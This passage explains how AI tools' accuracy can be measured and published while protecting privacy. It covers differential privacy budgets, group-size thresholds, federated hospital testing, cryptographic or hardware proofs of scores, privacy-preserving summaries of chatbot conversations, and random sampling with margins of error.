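Each new release about the same patients weakens their protection. If the clinic answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, a reader could average the answers and recover the count almost exactly. The ε values of separate releases therefore add up, and a publisher's privacy budget is the total it allows. After two releases at 0.5 each, the colleague's estimate for the last patient could be from 60% to 92%.

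If the clinic published a total for the same patients every month for a year, it would have to divide its overall budget of 0.5 by 12, and the noise in each release would have a standard deviation of about 34 cases. That is 3.4 percentage points for a group of 1,000 patients but 68 for a group of 50. The clinic could avoid most of this noise by reporting only new patients each month, since each patient would then affect only one figure.

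For the same reason, separate figures for adults and children use no more of the budget than a single figure, because no patient belongs to both groups. But if the clinic also breaks down the results by shift and by type of complaint, each patient appears in three tables. If each table gets a third of the budget, the noise in the children's figure rises from 14 points to 42, which could easily hide the gap.

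A patient with five visits can change the count by 5, so to protect that patient as well as one who came once, the clinic must either count only one visit per person or add five times as much noise.

Users see an accuracy figure that has been deliberately made slightly inaccurate, and they need to know the noise level and the size of the group to interpret it. They still have to trust the clinic's original count, because adding noise protects patients' privacy without checking whether the clinic counted carefully and honestly. The US standards agency NIST has published advice on judging claims of differential privacy, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

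### Results for separate groups

A simpler way to tell users more is to publish exact results for each group and leave out the smallest groups. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and reports its intended uses and its performance for different groups and conditions. A nurse who read a model card for the triage tool could see that it is 90% accurate for adults and 40% accurate for children. She would have to trust the developer, though, because it chooses the groups and the test data.

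Publishers set very different minimum group sizes for the results they release. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) leaves out any country, or any combination of country and task, with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. For topics that its software finds automatically, the minimum is 500 conversations and 250 accounts. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use released some results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

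A group can be large enough to protect privacy but too small to be informative. If a group has 15 conversations from 5 accounts, one person could have written 11 of them, so the group's success rate might mostly reflect that person's conversations. Even if all 15 came from different people, a success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Appel and colleagues seem to recognise this, because their charts include only countries with at least 200 conversations.

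Leaving small groups out of published figures harms users most when they have little experience of their own to rely on. A clinic that treats few infants can't learn much from its own cases about how reliable the system is for them, and other clinics that treat few infants can't publish a figure that would help.

### Running the test where the records are

Several small hospitals could produce a useful figure together, but they may not be allowed to pool their records. MedPerf, which its developers described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, lets them send the model to the data instead. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) explains the process. The organisers of a test register a set of software containers, self-contained packages that run the same way on different machines. One prepares the data, another holds the model, and another calculates the scores. Once an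 administrator approves the test, each hospital runs the containers on its own computers and shares only the scores.

Users can then see how much a model's performance varies between hospitals, as they could with the second Epic sepsis model. A hospital considering the model could look for the site most like itself.

Users have to trust each hospital to identify the correct outcomes, and each hospital has to trust that the containers do not copy its records. Preparing the data probably takes the most work. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* notes that MedPerf relies on software written for each test and has no complete way of translating between hospitals' formats and terms.

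Hospitals can easily calculate their combined accuracy by adding up their correct outputs and dividing by their total number of cases. A hospital that doesn't want to reveal even its own count can split it into random parts. If its tool was right for 80 patients, it can send 1,250 to one server and −1,170 to another. Each server adds up what it receives from all the hospitals, and adding the two sums gives the total number of correct outputs. Neither server learns any hospital's count unless the two share what they received.

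AUROC is harder to combine because it requires comparing every patient who has the condition with every patient who doesn't, across all the hospitals. *ppAURORA* (2021) computes it with three computing parties that compare and divide values without seeing them. This gives the exact AUROC for the combined data, whereas differential privacy would alter the result.

That precision can still expose records, because secure computation hides them during the calculation but does not limit what readers can infer from the answer. If two groups of hospitals publish exact totals that differ by one patient, a reader can still learn about that patient by subtracting one total from the other, as in the example at the start of this section. *DPAUC* therefore adds noise to a calculation that spans several institutions, which makes the published figure less exact.

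Some tests have to protect their answer key rather than patients. *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese medical test, keeps its answer key secret, as GLUE does. A hospital can have its model scored without sharing it, by running the model on its own machines and uploading only the model's answers. However, the hospital has to trust the organisers' answer key.

### Proof that a score is real

A vendor could invent an accuracy figure, or test one version of a model and sell another. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs.

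The vendor keeps the model's internal numbers, or weights, secret but fixed. It runs the model on public test cases and generates proofs that the outputs came from those weights. It then publishes the score with the proofs, which anyone can check. The method also works for fairness measures, so a vendor could prove its separate figures for adults and children.

With these proofs, buyers don't have to take the vendor's word for the result, but they still have to trust the test. Generating a proof takes more computing power for larger models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) reported the first such proof for a model of the size used on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and left language models to future work.

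Secure hardware offers another way to verify a score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how it works. Part of a processor runs in isolation, with encrypted memory that even the computer's operating system can't read. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs a report containing the fingerprint. The report also includes a number that the person checking it chose, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

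*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to AI tests. The vendor and the auditor load the model, the test questions and the scoring program into the isolated area, run the test, and publish the signed result in a public registry. Neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. Users can also check that the model they are using is the one that passed. But they have to trust the company that made the processor, because the signature depends on a key that traces back to that company.

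Either method would stop a vendor from making up a score, but neither would have helped Workado's customers much, because the 98.3% was a genuine result for academic text. A proof would have made the figure look more convincing but no more relevant to marketing copy. Similarly, a proof of a FrontierMath score would have confirmed that a model's answers matched the answer key, even where the key was wrong.

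### Summaries of private conversations

Chatbot companies hold far more evidence about their systems' performance than any test set contains, but removing names doesn't make the conversations safe to publish. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people openly stated their demographic details, then used a language model to infer those details from the rest. The model did well on country (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect) and gender (0.76), and less well on age bracket (0.51).

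*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method for learning from such conversations without anyone reading them. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details, and a final check removes any description that still contains them.

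In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Tamkin and colleagues also checked its output from 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the group descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Readers see a list of topics and how common each is. They have to trust Anthropic to run the process honestly, and the people whose conversations it covers have to trust the models to leave out private details. Tamkin and colleagues say the rich descriptions make it difficult to give a formal guarantee such as differential privacy.

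Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from data it planned to release, and they did not succeed. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider a strong enough attacker to rule it out. Their test shows that users' protection depends on attacks being impractical, though it does not show that anyone's real conversations have leaked.

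Urania, the system by Liu and colleagues, provides the formal guarantee that Clio lacks. It adds noise when it groups conversations, counts the size of each group, and counts the keywords in each group. A model then writes the descriptions from the keywords alone. The overall ε is the sum of the ε values for the three steps, as with the clinic's monthly totals.

Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, found that Urania's summaries deteriorate quickly when the privacy parameter ε is small. In their own method, a language model generates topics from a list of common keywords with noisy counts. As ε falls, fewer keywords survive and the topics become more general. If none survive, the model generates topics from its own knowledge. These topics might still look sensible, but they would contain no information about what people had discussed, so readers need to know ε before they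 rely on them.

### Success rates by type of task

Users can't tell from a list of topics how often the chatbot was right about each one. Appel and colleagues came closer to measuring this by having Claude judge whether it had completed the task in each of about a million conversations from November 2025.

| Type of conversation | Conversations | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 999,875 | 67% |
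| Developing and debugging software | 147,984 | 61% |
| Personal life management | 26,460 | 78% |

Someone who relied on the overall success rate of 67% would expect too much of Claude for programming. The rate also varies with how people use Claude. It was 49% when businesses sent requests through their own software, where Appel and colleagues could see only one request and one response at a time.

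With so many conversations, sampling error is at most about half a point either way for the figures in the table. Claude's judgement of its own work is a much larger source of doubt. Appel and colleagues compared its judgements with a researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations and describe the measures as accurate in direction but not exact. Claude may also find a bug in a program more easily than a flaw in personal advice, in which case part of the 17-point gap would come from the judging.

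The figures also depend on what people chose to ask. Appel and colleagues point out that if users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, the success rate will overstate what Claude can do. A user who tries something unusual should therefore expect a lower success rate than the published one.

Privacy is hardly an obstacle to publishing such figures for a topic this large. If each of the 26,460 conversations about personal life came from a different person, the noise added to protect privacy at ε = 0.5 would change the success rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. It is harder to find out which answers were correct.

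Other companies have used signs of user satisfaction instead. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by 7 to 1 when people were expressing themselves, but only by about 2 to 1 for technical help and multimedia, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). *Working with AI* (2025) compared Microsoft Copilot users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across work activities. Because people may be more critical in some tasks than in others, the study also had a language model judge whether Copilot completed each task. None of these measures would detect a wrong answer that satisfied the user and looked complete to the judge.

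The wording of the question put to the judge can also distort a success rate. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. They saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Since nobody could read the conversations, errors from a badly worded question were hard to catch. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

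Anthropic warns these researchers that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, even where it behaved well. A researcher measuring errors who asked "What did the assistant get wrong?" without allowing the answer "nothing" would get an alarming but useless error rate.

### What the tests of these summaries measured

Published tests of these summaries measure their quality and privacy, not their effect on users' trust. Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio found the right topics and left out private details. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those from a version without formal privacy protection, and Cohen and colleagues tested how well their topics separated and described the conversations. Appel and colleagues collected success rates mainly to study jobs and productivity. These measurements can't show whether a programmer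 who reads "61%" will check Claude's code more carefully.

The income-prediction experiment by Behzad and colleagues suggests that people respond to an AI's accuracy on similar cases. But participants saw that figure beside every prediction, whereas a chatbot user would have to find the success rate in a long report, decide which category her question belongs to, and remember the number while reading a persuasive answer. A company could test a more practical version by showing a random half of its users the success rate for the relevant type of task and recording how often each half accepted wrong answers.

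### Checking cases the user may already see

A clinic can avoid many of these difficulties by testing the tool on records its staff may already read. It draws a random sample of past patients and looks up the tool's output for each one. Someone who hasn't seen those outputs then uses the later diagnosis to decide what the right answer was. The clinic has to trust only its own records and judgement, but the test takes staff time.

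The 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

where *a* is the accuracy in the sample and *n* is the number of cases. At 80% accuracy, 50 cases give a margin of about 11 points, and 200 cases give about 5.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A sample of 50 is enough to discover that a tool advertised as 95% accurate is right only 80% of the time, but not to decide whether it is better than a nurse who is right 75% of the time.

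The clinic can learn more from the same 50 cases by sampling adults and children separately. A simple random sample would include only about 10 children, too few to say much about them. Suppose the clinic draws 20 adults and 30 children at random, and the tool is right for 18 of the adults and 12 of the children. The Wilson intervals run from about 70% to 97% for adults and from about 25% to 58% for children. The nurse would have good reason to stop deferring to the tool for children. To estimate overall accuracy, the clinic must weight the two results by each group's share of its patients (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%).

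Rare conditions need a similar approach. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a random sample of 50 will include only about two or three who have it. A hospital would learn more by sampling confirmed sepsis cases to see how many the tool caught, and separately sampling the tool's alerts to see how many were right.

A random sample also gives staff a fairer picture than a log of the tool's mistakes, because it includes the patients the tool sorted correctly.

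Chatbot users can do the same with their own conversations. A lawyer could pick 50 past questions at random, look up the answers in sources she trusts, and count how many the chatbot got right. If she has to skip questions she can't check, her result applies only to the kind she can check, which may be easier.

A local result applies only to the version of the system tested. When the vendor updates the triage tool, the clinic should draw a new sample, starting with the patients for whom the old version did worst.
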